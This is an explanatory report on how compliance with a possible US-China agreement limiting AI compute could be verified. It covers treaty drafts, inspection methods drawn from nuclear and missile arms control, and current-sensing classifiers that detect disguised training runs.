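# Verifying compute use under an AI agreement: inspectors, monitoring devices and refused access

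## What an AI agreement would limit and what would have to be checked

Verifying compute use means finding out what another party does with its AI chips. If rival states, above all the United States and China, agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was complying, because a state that held back alone could fall behind. States have spent decades working out such checks for nuclear arms control. No such agreement exists for AI, and much of the equipment needed to verify one has not been built.

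An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ of them a second in the number format usually used for training. Analysts often state the size of a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. Compute means the processing that AI chips do, whether measured in operations or in chip-hours.

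A datacenter is the building that gives the chips power, cooling and fast connections to one another. Developers use it for training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and a large training run can occupy many thousands of chips for months. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a customer's question. Much of the difficulty of verification comes from the fact that the same chips can do both.

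The case for limiting compute is that it is easier to check than the other things that go into AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that electricity has too many other uses to serve as a measure of AI work, while data and algorithms take up very little space. A hundred thousand chips fill a large building, where an inspector can count them, whereas a new training method fits on a pocket-sized drive. Only a handful of firms design advanced chips and fewer still can manufacture them, so a verifier could start from the producers' sales records and follow the chips to their destinations.

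That last advantage may shrink if more chips come from Chinese factories, because a count of American sales would miss them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under licence because China was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought China was probably many years behind.

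Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year, and chips get faster and more plentiful. Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on compute could hold off a given capability indefinitely. Verification would let states monitor frontier AI development and prepare defences before the newest capabilities spread. Their proposals cover only large-scale use, which they define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. This keeps inspectors away from small businesses and home computers, but Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might do harm while running at a much smaller scale.

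### The kinds of rule

The simplest rule to write down is a cap on training size, which bars anyone from training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. One draft agreement on superintelligence would set such a cap through a coalition led by the United States and China. The cap can be converted into chips and time. Suppose a datacenter runs 100,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run. It does about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, the datacenter would reach it in about 29 days.

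A pause goes further. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. Baker and colleagues, who list halts among the rules that states might want to verify, distinguish further development, which creates a new model, from further deployment, which creates new outputs from an existing one. A pause on development could therefore leave datacenters running, but only for inference. However, some inference also contributes to development, such as generating artificial training data for the next model or running an AI system that designs experiments for it.

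Under an advance declaration rule, developers can train models but must report the training first. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who would work alongside staff at laboratories and datacenters and make it extremely difficult to start an unapproved training run unnoticed. These inspectors could compare what they find with what the developer declared. Without a declaration, they would have to work out from scratch what a hall of identical machines was doing.

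The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would rather redirect compute than leave it idle. It is concerned about automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Under its proposal, experts would first specify which activities carry severe risks and at what threshold. If a company crossed the threshold, incentives would steer its chips and staff toward serving existing models to the public, building applications, or making AI safer and society more resilient. IFP does not claim that the time for this has come, but it wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines beforehand.

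An agreement to move compute from one use to another would probably be the hardest kind to verify. A verifier can check a cap by estimating total compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they run. To check a shift away from capabilities research, the verifier must know what the chips are being used for, and the same chips running the same model might serve paying customers in the morning and an automated research project in the afternoon. IFP proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute between kinds of training, other research and commercial inference, but a rival government would want more than a company's own figures.

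States might also write other rules, such as requiring developers to test each frontier model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before wide release. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the verifier's work is the same whichever rule the parties choose. The verifier has to establish which models, data and code the chips actually ran, then apply the rule's test.

### Four checks on one datacenter

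Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security, calling the party whose compute is checked the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The prover may be a company or a government. Their framework divides the verifier's task into four checks, which an imaginary case can illustrate. A state declares one datacenter with 100,000 chips. It says that 60,000 of them serve a chatbot, 30,000 are training a new model that will stay below the agreed cap, and 10,000 run weather simulations.

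The verifier first has to check whether the declared uses are accurate. It must establish whether the 30,000 chips trained the model that the operator presents, with the declared code and data, and whether the chatbot's answers came from the declared model. It also has to check the weather simulations, because an operator could hide a training run by declaring it as non-AI work.

An accurate declaration can still describe a violation. An operator might report everything truthfully and hope that nobody notices a missing approval or a set of prohibited biological sequences in the training data. So the verifier also checks whether the declared models, data and code have the required properties. At the imaginary site, the verifier would confirm that the new model's training total is under the cap, and run any safety tests the agreement prescribes on both that model and the chatbot.

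The verifier would also have to check that the declared uses account for all of the site's chip-hours, because the operator could honestly declare three lawful jobs and secretly run a fourth. Over ninety days, 100,000 chips supply 216 million chip-hours. A hidden job on 5,000 of them for the whole period would take 10.8 million chip-hours, which is large-scale use by Baker and colleagues' definition but only 5 percent of the site's capacity. An operator could try to hide it by overstating maintenance or the number of chips a chatbot needs. To catch it, the verifier would have to account for the site's chip-hours to within a few percent.

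The remaining check is that no undeclared sites exist. Baker and colleagues include secret buildings, undeclared clusters inside known datacenters, and large stocks of chips scattered over many small locations, if one party controls them all. An undeclared cluster could be, for example, a locked hall with another 20,000 chips next to the hall that inspectors visit.

A prover who means to cheat will do it in the way the checks are most likely to miss, so the whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If the first three checks each caught nine in ten violations and the search for undeclared sites caught one in three, the regime would catch about one in three. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a prover could also combine a little unaccounted work at a declared site with a little at a hidden one, each too small to count. They suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for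 each part at half the threshold for the whole.

These are arguments based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts, and the paper was circulated before peer review. It argues that states could eventually become confident in each of the four checks, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. Passing all four would establish only that the prover had kept to the technical rule, not whether staying under a given number of FLOP makes anyone safer.

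### Secret sites, forbidden jobs and sites that go dark

An agreement could fail in three ways that are easy to confuse.

The verifier does not know that a secret site exists. Better monitoring at declared datacenters does not directly help find it, though the verifier might learn from records or staff there where missing chips went.

Prohibited training can also take place inside a monitored site where inspectors have access and the devices work, hidden under a false label or in a gap in the accounts. The verifier may detect the violation without knowing who is responsible. A cloud company may have rented the chips to the customer who ran the job, and either might have acted without the government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues would rely on reporting duties to address this. A host government or cloud company should usually spot a violation on its own territory or machines before a foreign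 verifier does, so its failure to report one would count against it.

A declared datacenter goes dark when it keeps its chips and power but can no longer be checked, because guards turn the inspectors away or someone cuts off the monitoring devices. The chips may still be running at full speed. The verifier knows where the building is and how many chips it held at the last visit, but not what they are computing now. As the weeks pass, it also becomes less sure that the chips are still there.

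Baker and colleagues note that inspectors in nuclear non-proliferation can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. An AI agreement could also make refusal a procedural violation, even if nobody had caught the operator doing anything forbidden. Inspectors still wouldn't know what was happening inside the facility. The operator might be training a model far over the compute cap, running the same chatbot as before, or doing little while technicians repair a fault.

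Time matters more in this case than in the others. Breakout time is how long a party needs, once unobserved, to do what the agreement forbids. By the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100s starting from nothing would take about a month to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. A site that had already trained a lawful model to 80 percent of the cap could continue training it and exceed the cap in six days.

### The diplomatic and policy position in December 2026

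In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and IFP later put the number above 1,300. They asked the US government to support work with other countries on technical and political tools that would let governments control how fast automated AI development advances. According to the letter, as quoted by Fortune (2026), the world currently lacks those tools. The signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down, as the blogger thezvi stressed when endorsing the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Part of the motive was competition between the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement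 among them that a slowdown might become necessary and that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

In September, ahead of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). At the summit they announced a channel for such incidents and a standing dialogue. Washington named the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing named it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in or by November, according to the official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026).

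On 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and the results on AI came out mostly through later remarks to the press. Bessent told an interviewer that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, their timing or how they would apply. The Chinese account was vaguer. Xi spoke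 of working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The two governments have a dialogue, an agreed channel for incidents and a promise of guardrails, but they have not announced a limit on compute or a right to enter each other's datacenters. Neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with their understanding on military AI, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. The two countries kept competing during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas datacenters, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time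 that year at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

In the most recent step in the United States, officials met on 3 December with the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors might find information useful to a foreign verifier, but none of these commitments gives another government any view of American compute.

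People who favour slowing down disagree about what prevents it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, and so should widen it. The AI policy researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. Evaluations have kept placing Chinese models months behind American ones, yet the fear of losing has not subsided. If she is right, verification would remove the suspicion that the other side is cheating, which is one reason for refusing an agreement, but would do little to reduce the fear of losing the race.

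IFP wants the government to prepare anyway. It thinks the threat of legal action might be enough to enforce rules on American companies today, without new technology, but that rules for them alone could put them at a disadvantage against Chinese competitors. It therefore proposes a public AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead jointly with industry, to prototype and deploy the tools an international agreement would need. The consortium would coordinate hardware testbeds open to government, companies and nonprofits, launch prize competitions with philanthropic money, and arrange for one fully verifiable datacenter to be built. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would run their own programmes, and intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their help.

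IFP would also use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures jointly, while tightening the controls that keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from Chinese firms. Joint work has risks, and *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) urges governments to weigh them carefully before they begin. Both sides can more easily trust a device they helped design, but each also learns something about how the other builds and protects its systems.

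## What inspectors could establish inside a datacenter

In-person inspection requires little new technology, since inspectors can already count chips, install cameras and check what passes through a gate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has done much of the design work on such visits. According to MIRI's *Summary* of one of its reports, in-person inspection could begin almost immediately, but only under an agreement that gave inspectors physical access. No government has admitted foreign inspectors to an AI datacenter for this purpose, so claims about what they would find rest on design studies and on past inspections of missile factories and nuclear plants.

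### The rules in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a possible treaty article by article, with reasons. It would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, the limit would be 10²³ FLOP. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would first have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model described in the paper as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about three times the proposed training limit.

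The draft would also require states to register every cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s and keep it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, but three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would count. The threshold was chosen to fit the training limits. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

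Under the same limits, inspectors would have very little time at a large site. The imaginary datacenter of 100,000 H100s, working at the rate assumed earlier, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so an inspector who came once a day could miss an entire prohibited run. The draft therefore requires states to accept continuous verification at declared sites, using some mix of resident inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip-based devices and checks on declared work. The operator would have to switch off any chips for which the available methods could not give enough assurance.

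### Checking the declaration and the building

An inspection begins with the operator's declaration. Under the draft, each state would submit a register within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of chips in each cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead.

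Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a similar list, modelled on the itemised inventories that nuclear plants file with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Her list would also cover memory, storage, networking hardware and cooling systems. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because no authority has the power to demand it. A declaration commits the operator to specific statements that inspectors can test, but it doesn't prove anything about the site by itself or reveal chips that the operator left out.

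Inspectors could next compare the building with its floor plan and power supply. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 100,000 declared chips could use 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A locked hall with another 20,000 chips would need at least 14 megawatts more at full load. Inspectors could read the ratings on the transformers, follow the cables and cooling pipes, and ask to enter every room these supply.

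A datacenter's power capacity sets a rough ceiling on how many chips it can run, but doesn't give a count, because operators install spare capacity for breakdowns and growth. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that a good measurement of the energy reaching a datacenter could be converted into an estimate of the operations performed there, but warns that coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

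Nuclear inspectors have a comparable routine, in which they can check plants against design information that states give the IAEA. Scher and colleagues note that the agency also publishes guidelines for designing plants that are easier to inspect. Designing for inspection would also work well for new datacenters, which could have few gates and keep AI chips apart from other computers. But the layout of a nuclear plant limits what it can produce, and converting it takes construction work that an inspector might see, whereas an operator can switch a datacenter from serving a chatbot to training a model by starting a different program.

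### Counting the chips

Inspectors can test the register without examining all 100,000 chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the report that MIRI summarised, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose checking that a random sample of the listed chips is present. H100s commonly come eight to a server, so the imaginary site has 12,500 servers.

Suppose the operator has secretly moved 625 of the 12,500 servers, with 5,000 chips, to another building. Each server that an inspector picks at random from the register then has a 95 percent chance of being in its place. The chance that 59 such servers are all present is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent, so checking 59 servers would expose the removal with about 95 percent probability. If each check took ten minutes, one team could finish in about ten hours. An operator who instead took one chip from each of 5,000 servers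 would be easier to catch, because 40 percent of the servers would be missing a chip and six checks would give about the same probability of detection.

Small removals are much harder to find:

| Chips removed | Whole servers missing | Servers to check for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 625 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 125 | about 300 |
| 16 | 2 | about 9,700 |

The last row matches the draft's registration threshold. At a large site, inspectors could not detect the loss of two servers by checking any practical sample, so they would have to rely on cameras and gate controls.

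The calculation assumes that inspectors choose the sample on the spot. An operator who knew the list a day ahead could return those servers in time. It also assumes that each serial number belongs to the chip carrying it. A timed test calculation could expose an empty casing, but detecting a slower chip with a copied label would take more care. An H100 contains a secret cryptographic key that could identify it electronically. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well that key is protected, and anyone who extracted it could pass another chip off as the original.

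Even a perfect sample would not show whether the site holds chips that are not on the register. Arms inspectors faced a similar problem under START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces. They could confirm the declared number of items and also "confirm the absence of any other item", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects, Containers, Launch Canisters, Vehicles*.

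The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, limited such searches by size. Its inspection protocol, published by the Federation of American Scientists, let inspectors look inside structures, containers and vehicles only if they were large enough to hold a banned item. Inspectors could measure anything smaller from the outside. This kept them out of most of the host's cupboards and crates. The same rule would keep them out of very little in a datacenter, because the hardware they would be looking for is small. Two servers holding 16 H100s fit in the back of a van.

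### Seals and cameras

The chip count is accurate on the day inspectors make it, but to keep it accurate, they need to know whether anyone has moved chips since.

The IAEA, which Wasil and colleagues consider the most significant precedent for detailed inspection of hardware, uses seals and cameras. Nobody can open a sealed container or door without leaving visible damage, and each seal has its own identifier so that nobody can quietly replace it. The agency has more than 23,000 seals in place and collects data from over 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, according to a description that Scher and colleagues quote.

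Seals would work well on a hall of chips that the operator has switched off, or on crates of spares. They suit a working hall less well, because among 100,000 chips something will need repair on most days, and each repair would mean breaking a seal, watching the work and fitting a new one. Cameras interfere less. Datacenters already have them, though Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would install their own. These cameras, pointed at the racks, could show whether anyone removed a chip, brought in an undeclared one, or changed the cables between groups of servers.

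Someone could break a training limit without moving any chips, so a year of intact seals and unbroken footage would establish only that the same chips had stayed in the same racks, not what they had computed. Seals work better for stored nuclear material because anyone who wants to make a bomb from it has to take it out of storage, which breaks the seal.

### Thirteen years at a missile factory gate

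Gate control has a long working precedent. On 2 July 1988, 24 Americans arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, to watch the exits of a missile factory. The same day, 21 Soviet inspectors began the same work at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant, who could watch the gates at all hours and patrol the perimeter but could not go inside, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

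The missile plant at Votkinsk needed watching because it had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and went on assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. Inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile, and scan it to see the dimensions of what was inside. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look at the missile. The Soviet side did not know which canister they would choose, so it always ran some risk of discovery if it hid an SS-20 in one.

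According to the Federation of American Scientists, problems at the gate in the first year went to both governments and then to a joint commission in Geneva, and a memorandum set the equipment and procedures only in December 1989. In March 1990, the two sides disagreed over whether the American scanner, an oversized X-ray machine called CargoScan, was ready for use, and a missile left the plant during the dispute. Lifflander (2015) describes the episode as a rare low point in the treaty's implementation.

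A company in Magna, Utah, had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. Soviet inspectors could stop, weigh and measure vehicles above a certain size as they left the plant. The United States made no missile that could be mistaken for a banned one, and offered the plant for inspection for the sake of reciprocity. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and that the American commanders flew to Utah to see conditions for themselves. Complaints about one site could thus affect cooperation at the other.

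The INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, when the treaty's inspection rights expired. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START. According to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from DTRA, the US defence agency that supplied the monitors, START did not allow X-ray scanning, but monitors could look inside large vehicles and record a unique identifier on each missile that left. Under the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, escorts had to declare any covered object large enough to be or contain a monitored item at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate. Most of the equipment was simple. The State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists floodlights, measuring rods, tape measures and weight sensors. The inspected side provided the weight sensors.

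Much of this would also work for a chip inventory. Servers enter and leave by a few loading docks, and inspectors could record their serial numbers as START monitors recorded missiles. They would have to watch arrivals as well as departures, because an operator could break the agreement by bringing in undeclared chips. Technicians can carry a single chip, so the size rule would fail again, and inspectors would need to search bags and toolboxes as well as trucks.

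The larger difference is in what the site produces. A missile had to leave Votkinsk by rail before an army could use it, whereas a trained model is a file that the operator can send out through a fibre-optic cable or use inside the datacenter. Gate inspectors can account for the hardware, but they would have no measurement equivalent to the 20-centimetre difference between a banned missile and a permitted one.

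### Why standing beside a server reveals so little

An inspector walking through a working datacenter hall could see from the indicator lights that the servers have power and are moving data, but could not see whether they are doing training or inference. Both consist mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the rows of cabinets, the fan noise and the warm air are the same for each. Only training changes the model's weights, but those changes happen in the chips' memory, at trillions of bytes a second, and are not visible from outside.

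One server would hold only part of the evidence, even if inspectors could read its memory. In a large training run, thousands of servers each process a share of the data or hold a piece of the model. An inspector who copied one server's memory would have billions of numbers, with no label identifying the model they belonged to or how many operations had produced them. The agreement limits the total number of operations across all the machines over the entire run.

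The operator's screens are easier to read, but they display what the operator's software reports. A job listed as "customer chatbot" may have that name only because an employee typed it. To check what the job does, inspectors would have to see the program, confirm that the chips ran it, and compare its records with independent measurements. Wasil and colleagues list datacenter inspection as a way to detect unauthorised training, but add that it would probably need chips that keep activity logs.

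An inspector can more easily check machines that are supposed to be idle, because servers without power can't compute anything and a meter can confirm that no current is flowing. The draft's fallback of switching off doubtful chips is therefore much easier to check than a promise to use them lawfully. Switching them off is also expensive for the operator, who would lose all the permitted uses too. Network taps and other sensors are meant to give inspectors some evidence about machines that are running.

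### Interviews, records and the return visit

Staff and paperwork can alert inspectors to things they did not see. Wasil and colleagues suggest semi-structured interviews, in which inspectors ask prepared questions and follow up on the answers. A technician might mention a hall missing from the floor plan. Repair orders might list more servers than the register, or the staff rota might show engineers working all weekend on a job the operator described as routine maintenance. Inspectors can use these contradictions to decide where to look next, and sometimes to prove that a declaration was false.

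Consistent answers from employees prove less than contradictory ones, because employees may not know what a customer is running, and managers can coach those who do. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade inspection, including doctoring logs, concealing code and doing the work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers and have states offer them asylum. But it would also allow officials from a researcher's own government to attend interviews about banned research, which would give a researcher who feared that government good reason to say nothing.

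On the return visit, the inspectors compare the site with the record of the last one. They examine the seals, review the camera footage, draw a new sample and check whether the inventory matches the expected total. If 100,000 chips were present last time, 2,000 have arrived and inspectors have watched the destruction of 500, there should now be 101,500. The IAEA does a similar calculation for nuclear material, combining a plant's declared inventory with the agency's own measurements. Chips are easier to account for in that they can be counted exactly, while nuclear material can be powder, gas or liquid, and every measurement of it has some error. The draft closes one loophole by counting broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction.

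If the seals and footage are intact, inspectors have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has been at the site. If a camera failed for a week, they must count the chips again. Even with a correct count, they could not rule out that chips had left and come back, or tell what the chips had done in the meantime. The seven-hour run would have ended long before the next visit, and it might have left no evidence in the building unless the operator had kept honest records.

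### Who sends the inspectors

In the simplest arrangement, the rivals inspect each other. This requires detailed procedures, like those in the INF protocol. Each side submitted a list of up to 200 inspectors and could object to names on the other's list. The host examined the visitors' equipment on arrival, and the two sides stored it in rooms that opened only with both sides' keys. During short inspections, the host's escorts took the photographs with the visitors' instant cameras, and each side kept a print, so neither could later claim that the other had altered the picture.

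When rival states inspect each other, each can trust its own inspectors' report, and the inspectors have a strong incentive to be thorough. But this becomes harder to arrange as more states join, because two states need one agreement about visiting each other, whereas 20 would need 190. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In bilateral treaties, the parties supplied their own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47 percent of the time, about ten times the bilateral rate. These figures describe what negotiators chose and don't measure which arrangement caught more violations.

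An international secretariat can apply the same procedure everywhere, and an accused state cannot as easily dismiss the secretariat's reports as a rival's propaganda. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors. However, recruitment would be difficult because inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The companies under inspection would also be the most likely to hire inspectors away.

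Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a purpose-built organisation whose main layer would be a worldwide monitoring network. The network would use data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with information that companies volunteer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and would also go where the data looked abnormal. An anomaly could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state accusing another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspected state had a powerful protector.

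That would remove an obstacle, but someone would have to decide what counts as an anomaly. If the network covered 1,000 sites and each produced one false alarm every 100 days, inspectors would get ten a day. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more violations. Since the proposal does not say how to calibrate the triggers, nobody can yet estimate how often they would work. The host could also still refuse entry, as several states have done under other treaties.

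MIRI's draft combines the two older models. A technical body would coordinate inspections and keep the registers, while the United States and China would run their own verification alongside it and receive everything the body learned. Each country would have to admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each challenge inspection would need a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The Uppsala trigger would avoid this veto, though it is hard to see why two governments that wanted a veto would accept it. The veto is a smaller problem at declared sites, where resident inspectors don't need a new vote each time they enter a hall, but it remains a serious one for suspected secret sites.

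### How far access can replace technology

Many of the ideal verification tools don't exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspection, can often take their place. They estimate that chip registries and physical counts would be highly feasible within a year and jointly monitored gates within two years, while chips that report their own location would take two to four. Nobody has tested these estimates in a datacenter. Their argument is convincing for the location and number of chips, though, because the methods are ordinary and nuclear and missile inspectors have done similar work for decades.

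Physical inspection provides weaker evidence of what the chips are doing. More inspectors in the hall would see the same fans and lights. Greater access helps only if inspectors can examine the code and records, or control how the chips connect to one another. Scher and Thiergart recognise that code and model weights could become some of the most sensitive information a government has. A state might allow foreign inspectors at the loading dock for years and never let them read its training code. Managed access, which keeps an inspection within agreed limits, could protect some secrets, but every limit would also reduce the evidence available to inspectors.

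The inspectorate would also need a large staff. Keeping one post occupied around the clock takes four or five people on ordinary shifts. A site with two posts at the gates, two in the halls and one watching the cameras would need more than 20 people, close to the number stationed at Votkinsk. Forty such sites would need about 900, not counting translators or the host's escorts. By comparison, the chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, an average of two or three per facility, and relies on devices for much of the monitoring in between.

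Escorting foreign inspectors is also a burden. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, besides its work at Votkinsk, the American agency responsible for INF inspections conducted 452 inspections and escorted 270 foreign teams at sites in the United States and western Europe. Moving scattered chips into fewer buildings, as the draft would require, is probably the most effective way to limit the number of inspections and escorts.

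The draft makes an exception for sites that matter for national security, where it would allow less physical access and more automated monitoring, because armies and intelligence agencies would not want foreign inspectors near their machines. These are also places where a rival would most suspect a secret training run. Devices would have to take over from people there, and Scher and colleagues expect that chip-based mechanisms able to resist a capable state would need another two to five years of development.

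## Monitoring devices and physical limits: what tests have measured

Until chip-based mechanisms are ready, an inspectorate could fit other devices to existing datacenters. Sensors can measure the electricity that chips draw, and network taps can copy the data passing through cables. Other measures restrict what the machines can do. Slowing the links between racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, makes it harder to train one model across a whole hall, and regularly wiping memory deletes whatever a secret job has stored there. Tests so far have used individual chips, a single disk drive or computer simulations, and the figures for whole sites are engineering estimates.

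### Reading the current of one chip

A chip's current rises and falls many times a second, in a pattern that depends on the kind of calculation. During inference, the chip processes a prompt in a short burst of heavy computing, then produces the answer piece by piece, spending much of its time fetching data from memory. During training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, then applies the changes. This last step, called the optimiser update, briefly lowers the current.

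A Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a power cable, can record this pattern without going through the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put one on a single Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and used labelled examples to teach a classifier to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work. It was right 97 percent of the time on models that were not in those examples. They then disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of recordings for three disguises but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98 percent.

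In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chip's built-in readings of power, memory use and other activity to detect training. They collected 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and reached about 98 percent accuracy overall but only 43 percent on the hardest disguise. Built-in readings need no new hardware, but the operator's software reports them and could replay an old recording while a different job runs.

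Both classifiers learned from examples of prohibited training, so they may miss disguises the verifier did not think of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested the opposite approach, in which the verifier records only the work the operator has declared and then flags anything that looks different.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating text and standing idle. Software cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each by 25 features of the signal's shape, ignoring its overall strength. An isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers, was then trained on windows of permitted work. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and a window that takes few splits to separate from the rest gets a high score.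 The alarm threshold was set so that 5 percent of windows from further recordings of permitted work would exceed it. A new window began every second, and an alarm required three of five consecutive windows to exceed the threshold.

The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also hid episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes in a day of permitted inference. The monitor detected all 188 complete episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

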